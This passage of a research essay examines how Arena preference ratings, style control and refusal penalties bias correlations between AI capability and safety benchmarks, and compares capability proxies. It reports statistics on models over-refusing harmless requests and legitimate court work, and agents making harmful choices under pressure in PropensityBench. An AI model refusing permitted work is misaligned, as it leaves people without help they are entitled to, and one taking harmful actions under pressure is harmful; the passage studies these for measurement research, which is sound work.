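|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Assuming that normalising gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival has an advantage equal to 43 rating points, which raises its chance of winning an otherwise even match to 56%. The three formatting features together add about 13 points.

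The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so a regression without length attributes some of length's effect to lists. Any feature in the regression can similarly absorb the effect of a missing one, and all three versions of the regression omit refusals.

### Who moved in August 2024

The models in the first style-controlled rankings are now old, but the changes show how much the adjustment could matter.

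| Model | Rank on all prompts | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

Two small models that had shared sixth place with much larger ones fell well below them after style control. A better measure of capability would probably also rank the small models lower, so this is some evidence that the adjustment brings ratings closer to ability. Claude 3 Opus rose mainly because of its plain formatting. Adjusting for formatting alone moved it from 16th to eighth, while adjusting for length alone moved it only to 14th.

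Ranks can exaggerate such changes when many models have nearly equal scores.

### Length and formatting on another platform

Voters elsewhere have similar tastes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a leaderboard built from votes in the company's own chat application, which occasionally asks users to compare the model they are talking to with another, without naming either. Most of these users are casual, and about 60% took part in three or fewer comparisons. Only 12.4% of the prompts were about coding.

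An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the one it was compared with won 20% of the time, and an answer 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These are raw win rates, so they also reflect differences between the models that write long answers and those that write short ones.

Scale AI adjusts its model rankings for length, formatting and loading time. With all three adjustments, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to eighth, mainly because both wrote long answers. Claude Opus 4 without extended thinking rose from sixth to third. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text, and adjusting for formatting alone raised it from ninth to fifth. Neither Scale nor Arena adjusts for refusals.

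### Emoji and sentiment

In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and the chatbot's tone to the regression, alongside length and formatting. Gemini 2.0 Flash read each conversation and labelled the tone on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose. Positive tone kept a strong positive coefficient even when Arena removed the formatting features from the regression. Neutral and negative tones had negative effects.

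Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. A 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points, far more than Caoui's estimate of 9 points for a positive tone. Caoui's estimate covers all positive answers, not just the most enthusiastic, and controls for the model and other features of the answer. The raw win rates also include any quality advantage that enthusiastic models have, so they overstate the effect of tone.

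Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests this comes from requests such as "Roast me", where voters reward a chatbot for playing along instead of deflecting. In those battles, the tone label partly measures whether the model did what the user asked.

Sentiment control might remove some of the refusal penalty, because the labeller's instructions define a negative tone as "slightly dismissive" or "mildly critical", which fits a refusal that lectures the user. But a polite refusal could be labelled neutral or even positive, and the adjustment would then remove little or none of the penalty.

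### The version on the default leaderboard

Style control has been the default on the text leaderboard since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues, and it still appears to be. LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmark results, called the style-controlled text ratings the "default view" in October 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon's style-controlled score was 1527.5 on 28 October, which matches the 1527 on the text leaderboard Arena (2026) published on 22 November.

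The default adjustment probably doesn't include emoji or sentiment. Arena planned to add sentiment control to every category, but the 140,000 battles that LMArena (2025) released in July 2025 included only token and formatting counts as style control data. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site has logged every change to its methods since July 2025, and the entries up to late October 2026 don't mention adding sentiment. The current adjustment therefore most likely consists of the four original features and the two corrections from May 2026 for votes that begin in direct chats.

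The search leaderboard is an exception. In August 2025, Arena made ordinary Bradley-Terry scores the default there because it had noticed that style affects votes on search answers differently. Arena publishes both versions of the scores for text, vision, search and document tasks, so researchers should report which one they use.

### Refusals are also short answers

LMSYS mentioned "common words associated with refusal" as a feature the regression could include, but left it out. The adjustment can therefore affect the refusal penalty only through length and formatting.

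Suppose a 60-token refusal is compared with a 400-token answer from an equally strong model. The proportional difference in length is −340/460, or −0.74. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 (an assumed figure), the refusal is about 2.5 standard deviations shorter. With the published length coefficient of 0.249, its expected chance of winning falls from 50% to 35%. The regression attributes those 15 percentage points to brevity, so they don't lower the model's estimated strength.

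Pasch's estimates imply a total loss of about 41 points when a refusal is one standard deviation shorter than the answer it replaces. Style control would remove a little over a third of that loss, so a model would lose about 1.9 rating points instead of 2.9 for each percentage point of ethical refusals.

The share could easily be smaller. Pasch's regressions estimate the effects of length and refusing separately, and length accounts for only 0.5 of the 2.9 points, so removing just the length effect leaves the 2.4 points used earlier. Both estimates are inferred from other measurements. A direct test would compare models' refusal rates with their ratings before and after style control.

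Style control leaves a substantial bias among close rivals, even under the larger estimate of its effect. In the earlier example with close rivals, the full penalty of 2.9 points would lower the correlation between rating and safety from its true value of 0.40 to about 0.04. Style control would raise it only to between 0.10 and 0.16.

How much rating a model recovers also depends on how it refuses. A one-line refusal receives more credit than a long one that gives reasons, and a long, vague answer that avoids the question may receive none. Some models may also gain from other models' refusals. If short refusals make brevity look less popular than it is, the length coefficient will be too large, and the regression will give too much credit to every model that writes concisely.

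### Caveats make answers longer

Style control may slightly strengthen the bias from hedging. A caveat loses votes, but it also adds words, and longer answers win votes. Adjusting for length removes the advantage of the extra words but leaves the penalty for the caveat.

If a model adds a 40-token caveat to every 300-token answer, the extra length is worth only about 9 rating points under the same assumptions as before. Caoui and Pasch estimate that the hedging itself loses the model roughly 37 to 70 points. Their estimates already hold length constant, so they are closer to the penalty in an adjusted rating than in an unadjusted one.

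Style control helps when answer length affects both the votes and the safety score, as it may in *CogManip* and *Phare*. Removing the effect of length from the rating removes that source of circularity.

### When a longer answer is a better answer

Style control can also remove too much. It attributes the extra votes for a long answer to style, even when the answer won because it contained more useful information. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better.

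Wu and Aji's experiment suggests that this problem is real. Correct answers of about 100 words scored 121 points higher with the crowd than correct answers of about 50 words, and 133 points higher with the experts. If length had appealed only to careless readers, the gap should have been smaller among the experts. The experts' ratings were rough, but they suggest that the longer answers were more useful.

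Suppose half of Arena's length coefficient reflects better content. If a model's answers are usually one standard deviation longer than its rivals', style control lowers its rating by 43 points when about 22 would be fair. That error is larger than the 20-point gap between first and fifth place on the text leaderboard of 22 November 2026. If more capable models tend to write longer answers for good reasons, the adjusted ratings understate their lead.

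The adjustment for loading time in *SEAL Showdown* carries a similar risk. Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users associate waiting with more careful work, but notes that the regression may omit another cause. Adjusting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. Extended thinking helped Claude models on harder prompts, so part of what the adjustment removed may have been better reasoning.

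Newer Arena votes give some evidence of how far length stands in for quality. In a blog post, Liu (2026) analyzed 140,000 LMArena battles and tried to predict the winner from 11 features of the text, without using its meaning or the models' names. The predictions had an AUC of 0.656, meaning they ranked a winning answer above a losing one 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was the strongest predictor.

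The coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14 when Liu looked only at battles between models with similar win rates. Much of the apparent preference for length was therefore probably a preference for better models, which tend to write more. Arena's regression largely avoids this error because it estimates each model's strength together with the effect of length. Its estimates can still be biased when a model writes longer answers to the questions it answers best.

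The evidence is too weak to support Liu's conclusion that the top of the leaderboard has become "a beauty pageant". In close matchups, the style features were weak predictors, with an AUC of 0.585. The models' overall win rates were even weaker predictors, at 0.53, but that was almost inevitable because Liu had chosen pairs with similar win rates. Some of the remaining effect of style may also come from content.

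In the same analysis, a score for flattery did not predict votes (p = 0.72). This is mild evidence that flattery doesn't win battles, although a score based on surface features can't detect whether a model agreed with a user's mistake. Liu also computed a hedging score but reports no result for it.

The length effect seems to have lasted beyond 2024, since LMArena found the style coefficients "fairly stable" over time in its 2025 data. Researchers could measure how much of the effect is due to style by randomly assigning voters to see shorter or plainer versions of the same answer. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials.

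For now, comparing results with and without style control is a useful check. If the correlation with safety changes a lot, length and formatting affect the result. If it hardly changes, refusals could still be biasing both versions.

### Adding refusals to the regression

A researcher with access to the votes can treat refusing like any other feature. For each vote, the new variable is 1 if only A refuses, −1 if only B refuses, and 0 if both or neither do. LMArena's released code, *Arena-Rank*, already accepts extra features, but the researcher first has to classify every answer as a refusal or not.

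In Pasch's figures, an ethical refusal reduces the expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to about 15%. The coefficient might therefore be about −1.7, which is equivalent to losing about 300 rating points in that battle.

Ethical and technical refusals need separate variables. If the rating is meant to measure capability, it should probably keep much of the penalty for technical refusals, since a model that lacks the knowledge to answer is less capable. Controlling only for ethical refusals keeps that penalty, but it may also remove some information about capability, because some ethical refusals come from misreading the question.

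A single coefficient also applies the same correction to every ethical refusal, even though some refusals lose more votes than others. The correction would be too large for models that explain their refusals well and too small for models that refuse bluntly. A refusal that the classifier misses gets no correction and still counts against the model in full.

This approach is better for measuring capability than reversing the votes against refusals, as Movva and colleagues did, because reversing them replaces the penalty for refusing with a bonus.

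### Dropping votes that involve a refusal

A simpler method is to discard every battle in which either answer refuses. This requires identifying refusals, but not estimating how much voters dislike them. In Pasch's data, ethical and technical refusals made up 5.9% of answers, so this would remove between 6% and 12% of battles, depending on how often both models refuse in the same battle. The margin of error would grow by at most about 6%.

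The greater risk is that the remaining battles are no longer representative. Suppose a model would win 50% of all battles if it always answered, but it refuses in 5% of them, and would have won 70% of those. It then wins only 48.9% of the remaining battles, so its rating is about 7 points too low. If it would have done badly on the refused prompts, its rating is too high. The method works well only if models are about as strong on the prompts they refuse as on the rest.

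Arena's leaderboard formerly had a category called "Exclude Refusal". Neither Arena's changelog, which starts in July 2025, nor the guide to leaderboard filters that Arena updated in March 2026 mentions it, so readers can't learn from them how the category identified refusals, how much it changed the ratings, or whether it solved the problem. If the leaderboard history that Arena has released includes "Exclude Refusal", a researcher could measure its effect on older models by comparing their scores in that category with their overall scores.

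### Restricting the prompts

A third approach is to use ratings only from subjects where models rarely have a reason to refuse, such as mathematics. Arena publishes separate ratings for different categories of prompt, so this doesn't require access to individual votes. It also selects battles by what the user asked, not by how a model responded, so a cautious model's refusals don't affect which prompts count toward its rating.

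A mathematics rating is a narrower measure and may be a poor predictor of how well a model writes or gives advice. A change in the correlation with safety could also come from the switch to mathematics rather than from the absence of refusals.

Removing prompts that a moderation tool flags would keep more subjects, but it would remove only about 30% of the ethically refused prompts in Pasch's data.

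Technical prompts can also trigger refusals, as Claude Fable 5's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1 showed. A safety filter could therefore still affect a coding rating, especially if many of the prompts concern cybersecurity.

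## Which safety scores share traits with the ratings

If voters penalise refusals, this biases the correlation between Arena scores and safety scores only when refusing also changes the safety score. Some safety tests count refusals directly, while others count harmful actions or lies, which a model can often avoid without refusing.

### How refusing affects each kind of test

| What the test counts | Effect of refusing more on the safety score | Bias if voters penalise refusals |
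|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests | Higher (measured) | Capable models look less safe |
| Harmful requests refused and harmless ones answered | Higher on one half, lower on the other (measured) | Depends on how the halves are combined |
| Harmful actions by agents | Perhaps slightly higher (weak evidence) | Probably small |
| Lies or manipulation, scored by a judge | Higher or unchanged (inferred) | Capable models look less safe, or no bias |

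Tests that contain only harmful requests, such as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, are the most exposed to circularity. Their score is the share of requests that a model refuses, so a model that refused everything would get full marks. That model would fail the harmless half of a test that includes both harmful and harmless requests.

An agent can stay safe by abandoning its task or by continuing to look for a safe way to finish it. The last row of the table is an inference from how such tests work. A model that declines to answer has not lied, and if a model rejected the hidden goal in *CogManip*, the judge would find little manipulation. Warmth and length probably matter more on these tests than refusals do.

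How a test scores refusals can matter more than its subject. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and counted refusals as wrong on any question with a correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. A lower WMDP score counts as safer, so these refusals made the model look as if it lacked dangerous knowledge. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, the same rule would make a model that refuses often look less truthful.

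### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

Voters mainly penalise refusals of harmless requests. A safety test that uses harmful requests is therefore circular to a degree that depends on whether the models that refuse harmless requests also tend to refuse harmful ones.

XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of over-refusal. It has 250 handwritten harmless prompts, such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?", that resemble harmful ones, and a set of harmful prompts for comparison. It soon became too easy. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all the harmless prompts properly.

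To make a larger and harder test, Cui and colleagues had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, write harmful requests in ten categories. Mixtral then turned each request into five harmless ones that a model might still refuse, and three other models voted on whether the results were harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, from which the researchers selected about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. They added 600 harmful prompts to catch models that answer everything.

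Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusal rates on the harmful prompts and on the hard harmless ones was 0.89. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard harmless prompts, while Llama 3.1 70B refused 3%. The refusal rate on these prompts fell from 57.4% to 12.7% over successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the last version also refused only 62% of the harmful prompts.

An experiment in the same paper suggests that a single tendency can lead a model to refuse both harmful and harmless prompts. Cui and colleagues told four models in a system prompt to be helpful and safe, and all four refused more prompts of both kinds. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 on harmless ones, while Mistral Large's rose by about 20 and 10. On a two-sided test that weighted both halves equally, the instruction would lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by about 10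 points and raise Mistral Large's by about 5. Combining the halves therefore doesn't reliably cancel the effect of refusing.

The 0.89 is probably too high as a general estimate. Cui and colleagues chose the hard prompts because models had refused them, and they acknowledge that this amplifies the results. The models are also old, and many belong to the same families.

Desai and colleagues provide newer figures from several tests, including XSTest and OR-Bench. They found an average rank correlation of −0.42 between refusal and over-refusal scores, where a higher over-refusal score means the model refuses fewer harmless requests. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore still tend to refuse more harmless ones. The correlation was −0.51 for the 27 models released before October 2024 and −0.30 for the 26 released since. With so few models, the difference could be chance, but it is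 consistent with developers learning to separate the two kinds of refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found almost no relation between the two.

The next table applies the earlier worked example for close rivals (a = −0.5 and d = 0.6) to these correlations, with signs reversed where necessary. It assumes that voters react only to over-refusal and that the safety test credits only refusals of harmful requests. It also treats the rank correlations as ordinary ones, so the results are approximate.

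| Source | Correlation between the two kinds of refusal | Circular term | Correlation between rating and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 0.89 | −0.27 | 0.12 |
| Desai and colleagues, older models | 0.51 | −0.15 | 0.22 |
| Desai and colleagues, newer models | 0.30 | −0.09 | 0.28 |
| *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.35 |

The last column would show 0.36 if there were no circularity. A study of 2024 models that used a plain refusal test could therefore have been badly biased. The same study of newer models would have a lower risk of bias. In a sample with a wide range of ability, the bias would be small even at 0.89.

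### Agents that give up on a task

*PropensityBench* counts harmful actions, but a model that readily refuses might still score well by giving up. Sehwag and colleagues allow a rough check by reporting an abandonment rate, the share of pressure levels at which a model quit the task. In the table, safety is again 100 minus the percentage of runs with a harmful choice. Both columns come from the runs in which the forbidden tool had a harmful-sounding name.

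| Model | Safety | Abandonment |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89.5 | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.8 | 28.2% |
| o4-mini | 84.2 | 9.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 77.1 | 26.2% |
| o3-mini | 66.8 | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.9 | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.6 | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.5 | 7.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.0 | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 24.8 | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.2 | 19.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.0 | 5.2% |

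The two columns have a covariance of 65.8 and standard deviations of 26.9 and 13.0, so their correlation is 65.8 / (26.9 × 13.0), or about +0.19. Their rank correlation is +0.28. Fisher's method gives a 95% interval of −0.43 to +0.69 for the +0.19 correlation, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate negative relation to a strong positive one.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini account for much of the correlation's weakness because they were among the safest models but rarely gave up. Without them, the correlation would be +0.52. At most pressure levels, they must have used up their turns by retrying the broken tool, looking for information or sending messages. GPT-4o gave up far more often than any other model, yet still made a harmful choice in 46% of runs.

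Abandonment is also a poor measure of refusal in chat. The agent's task is legitimate, and it may stop only because the safe tool keeps failing. A model could abandon tasks often and still answer every borderline question on Arena. The +0.19 may also be slightly too high, because a run ends at the first harmful choice and a model that makes one early may have fewer chances to give up.

If abandonment reflected a general readiness to refuse, the circular term would be *a* times its correlation with safety. The 12 models range from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the broad-sample value of *a*, about −0.07, is more suitable. The term is then about −0.01, or −0.05 at the top of the interval. On these assumptions, refusals changed the published correlation of 0.10 by much less than its sampling error.

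### Safety tests with the same label can disagree

Desai and colleagues found that safety tests often rank models differently, so a single test may not settle which models are safer. They grouped benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, such as reasoning or refusal, and correlated the resulting rankings of models. They excluded eight benchmarks, four because they barely separated the best models from the average one and four because answer formatting distorted the scores.

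Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models similarly. For refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising harmful text), correlations between tests with the same label varied widely and were often near zero or negative. On average, the correlation within a label was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety. The gap was 0.38 among newer models, so the disagreement among safety tests isn't limited to older models.

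Low agreement doesn't mean the tests are bad. Desai and colleagues point out that a concept like bias may have several parts, and that they chose the labels themselves. Most of their 53 models are small or old by late-2026 standards, so the leading models might show a different pattern.

Some safety tests also track capability. In BBQ, a bias test, a model may be told only that Maria and John go to the gym together and then asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can get it wrong through prejudice or poor reasoning. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. In the model releases Desai and colleagues checked, BBQ was the only bias test reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

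By contrast, more capable models did worse on tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour. These include WMDP, which gives a model a lower safety score the more it knows.

A correlation between capability and one safety score therefore doesn't carry over to another. The 0.10 correlation from *PropensityBench* is not evidence about refusal tests, and a strong correlation with BBQ would be weak evidence about how agents behave under pressure. An estimate of circularity for one score doesn't carry over either, because refusals affect each score differently.

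The format of a test may matter too. Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests and found that two tests were more likely to produce similar rankings if both used an AI judge than if both measured the same concept. SGBench-mcq, a multiple-choice refusal test, correlated at about 0.5 with two reasoning tests and grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal tests scored by an AI judge.

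This is limited evidence that the judges create the similarity. All the other refusal tests in that comparison used an AI judge, while none of the reasoning or comprehension tests did, so the effects of format and subject are hard to separate. Several of the tests also used different judges.

### AI judges are kinder to ethical refusals

Researchers often use an AI judge in place of human voters because it is cheaper and faster. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. But refusals made up only about 6% of answers in Pasch's Arena data, so a judge could have high overall agreement with human voters and still rate refusals differently than they do.

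Pasch (2025) tested this in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, using the same 49,938 battles as the earlier refusal study. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B each read the prompt and both answers, then chose a winner or declared a tie. Ethical refusals won 8% of their battles when Arena's users were the judges, 31% when GPT-4o was and 27% when Llama was.

That comparison exaggerates the difference between the judges and users because the judges declared far fewer ties, so ordinary answers also won more often with them. Ethical refusals lost 50% of the time with GPT-4o, 51% with users and 58% with Llama. Counting a tie as half a win makes the results easier to compare.

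| Type of answer | Arena users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.5% | 50.5% | 51.5% |
| Ethical refusal | 28.5% | 40.5% | 34.5% |
| Technical refusal | 35.5% | 34.0% | 28.5% |

The judges were still more lenient than users towards ethical refusals, and the difference was clear for GPT-4o. Neither judge was more lenient than users towards technical refusals, and Llama was harsher. Users disliked ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both judges showed the opposite pattern.

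Pasch's regressions, which account for length and the opposing answer, give similar results. By the same conversion as before, each percentage point of ethical refusals lowers a model's rating by about 2.1 points with users, 1.4 with Llama and 0.6 with GPT-4o. (Pasch's first study, with somewhat different controls, gave 2.4 for users.) For technical refusals, the drops are 1.2 with users, 1.9 with Llama and 1.3 with GPT-4o.

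Pasch suggests that safety training leads judges to treat an ethical refusal as responsible behaviour. The study can't confirm this because it didn't vary the judges' training. Both judges date from 2024, but the distinction still matters for newer models. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classified 3,200 responses, most models justified their refusals on ethical grounds.

If GPT-4o replaced the voters, ethical refusals would lower a model's rating by about 70% less, so correlating the rating with a refusal test would be less circular. The rating would also be a worse guide to what users want. GPT-4o's leniency toward refusals may also matter for studies that use a model as a judge to measure how much caution reduces helpfulness. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge helpfulness, and if it is similarly lenient, human voters would penalise safety training more than their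 results suggest.

A judge that scores safety can instead make the circular term more negative if it rewards any refusal that sounds responsible, even when the request was harmless, because human voters mark the model down for the same refusal. Using the same judge for both scores would weaken this conflict, but any other bias in the judge, such as a preference for long answers, would then affect both scores.

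The risk is smaller when the judge only has to recognise a refusal. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), three AI judges agreed almost perfectly on which outputs were refusals (a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less about disclaimers (0.75 to 0.80). They found refusals in 6.4% of translations and 7.2% of summaries, although all the tasks were legitimate court work. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) compared two judges on real chat logs and found that they agreed on 89% of answers, so even simple labels contain some error.

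A judge's own caution can affect its verdict more when it has to decide whether a request was harmful. Cui and colleagues tried Claude 3 Opus as a moderator for OR-Bench and dropped it because its verdicts were too conservative. A judge like that would label some harmless requests as harmful and count a model's refusals of them as safe behavior rather than over-refusal.

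## Measuring capability without preference votes

Several measures of capability avoid preference votes, but each has faults, so using two that fail in different ways is safer. In studies that leave votes out, the correlation between capability and safety still ranges from about −0.5 to +0.5, depending on the safety test.

A good proxy for capability uses questions whose answers can be checked against fact. It doesn't reward or penalize tone, caveats or presentation, so *a* = 0 in the earlier equations. It covers every model in the study, because dropping models without a score changes the sample. The best models should also score well below full marks, because scores near the maximum are too close together to distinguish them.

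A rough measure of capability that ignores a model's manner is better than a precise one that rewards it. In the earlier worked example, random noise weakened the correlation far less than the voters' dislike of a shared trait did.

Tests with fixed answers can still penalise refusals, as Claude Fable 5's results on GPQA Diamond showed.

### The first principal component of benchmark scores

Ren and colleagues built the capabilities score in *Safetywashing* from test results alone, in five steps:

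1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks covering common sense, knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, including MMLU and GSM8K.
2. They rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that tests with widely spread scores would not dominate.
3. They used principal component analysis to find 12 weights, one per benchmark. The squares of the weights add up to 1, and the weights make the weighted sum of a model's scores vary as much as possible across models. This sum is the first principal component.
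4. They took each model's weighted sum as its capabilities score. Among the examples in the paper, it runs from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.
5. They computed the Spearman correlation between this score and each safety benchmark.

Using ranks in the last step is sensible. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so a one-point gap can mean different things at different places on the scale.

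The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' scores. If every pair of the 12 benchmarks had the same correlation r, its share would be

(1 + 11r) / 12

The benchmarks' average correlation of 0.675 gives 70%, almost exactly the reported figure. All the weights are equal in that simple case, so the capabilities score is probably close to a plain average of the rescaled results. The score works because the tests mostly rank models in the same order.

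The method needs a result for every model on every benchmark, which is easiest to get for open models. The score also depends on the choice of tests, so a score based mostly on multiple-choice exams will partly measure skill at multiple choice. Saturated tests are a particular problem. When most models score near 100% on a test, the rescaling in the second step makes the small remaining differences, many of them noise, count as much as real differences on harder tests.

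### Epoch AI's stitched index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to compare models that took different tests. Their method, developed at the research group Epoch AI, gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Each benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A least-squares fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. To fix the scale, the researchers gave WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

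On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 with high reasoning has 2.65. The formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%, a gap of 10 points. On a harder test with the same slope and a difficulty of 2, it predicts 40% and 66%, a gap of 26 points. Adding harder tests therefore makes it possible to keep telling models apart as they improve.

The index also predicts results that were not used to build it. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the length of task that models can complete, where length is the time the task takes people. Individual benchmarks accounted for a median of 62%.

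The paper's data contain 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores are missing. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, which limits coverage of obscure models. Some scores come from outside sources that tested different models in different ways.

A more serious problem for safety research is that a single number fits some developers' models better than others. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A developer's position on the index can therefore depend on which tests were run on its models. Because developers also differ in safety, these errors could change the measured correlation between the index and safety.

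Epoch AI now maintains a version of the index with a confidence interval for each model. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

### The Artificial Analysis index

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own evaluations, so its results are more uniform. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Most of them check answers or test whether code works, but three reward traits that voters or safety tests may also reward:

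- AA-Briefcase, a set of office projects, makes up 15% of the index. Its rating combines success on the tasks with AI judges' comparisons of how good the analysis is and how professional the result looks.
- A further 5% is for a low hallucination rate on factual questions, which an honesty test might also reward.
- AutomationBench-AA, also 5%, gives no credit for a task if the agent breaks a rule about what it must leave unchanged. A safety test for agents could count the same mistake.

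The last two would create a positive bias, making capable models look safer than they are. A researcher can avoid this bias by averaging only the other components.

The index's components also change. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the largest weight, 20%, to office tasks compared by AI judges, and 6% to GPQA. Version 5.0.1 includes neither. An August update from Artificial Analysis (2026) raised scores slightly just by changing the grading models. An earlier revision, described in DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, replaced three popular tests that the top models had largely mastered. These revisions leave room for top models to score higher, but a study should take all its scores from one version.

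Someone who needs a longer history can refit the individual results. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) did this for 733 model versions, using a statistical model similar to Epoch AI's. The typical version had 17 results, and the uncertainty in its estimated capability was about 0.12 standard deviations. Errors of that size would weaken a correlation by less than 1%, assuming one number describes capability well. The paper also fitted separate scales for knowledge and for agent tasks, which could serve as two different proxies.

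### MMLU plus GPQA

A researcher can also give every model in a study a small set of exams. Wang, Han and colleagues did this in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a July 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks. They gave each model the same 500 MMLU questions and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, then averaged the two standardised scores. Running the tests themselves seems to have helped, since MMLU fitted the main pattern in their data much better with these scores (a loading of 0.74) than with developers' published scores (0.42).

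Both exams in the composite have clear right answers, so a friendly tone doesn't raise the score. The composite measures knowledge and reasoning on exam questions, but not the ability to plan or use tools. The exams are public, so leaked questions could raise some developers' scores more than others'.

MMLU also leaves leading models little room to improve. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models on a multilingual version of MMLU, and the average score was between 84% and 89% in every language.

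Testing may also fail to cover every model. Wang and colleagues had to leave out Kimi K2.6 and two Nemotron 3 models because they gave usable answers to fewer than half of the questions or reasoned without stopping. They got no valid exam scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Refusals can lower an exam score more than an Arena rating. MMLU scores in the audit had a standard deviation of 8.7 points. A model that would get 85% right but refuses 1% of the questions loses about 0.85 points, or 0.1 standard deviations. On Arena, the same rate of ethical refusals lowers a rating by about 0.02 standard deviations in a broad sample. Models have less reason to refuse exam questions, but researchers should still count the refusals.

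### Arena votes on mathematics or code

Ratings from Arena's mathematics or coding votes cover nearly every model and have no ceiling. Voters can check some of these answers, for instance by running the code, but their votes are still preferences, and Caoui found that style matters even for coding. These ratings also come from the same site as the overall Arena score, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either measures capability.

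### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For models without a published figure, Ren and colleagues estimated it as

6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The way a model responds cannot affect this number, and the number has no upper limit.

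Training compute is a poor measure of capability across different years, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model could match one trained two years earlier with 36 times as much compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities.

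Compute figures are also hard to get for the leading models. Anthropic says public estimates for its models have typically been too high, and that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The formula also leaves out later training and the computation a model uses while answering. Compute is most useful as a check within a group of open models released at about the same time.

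### How the proxies compare

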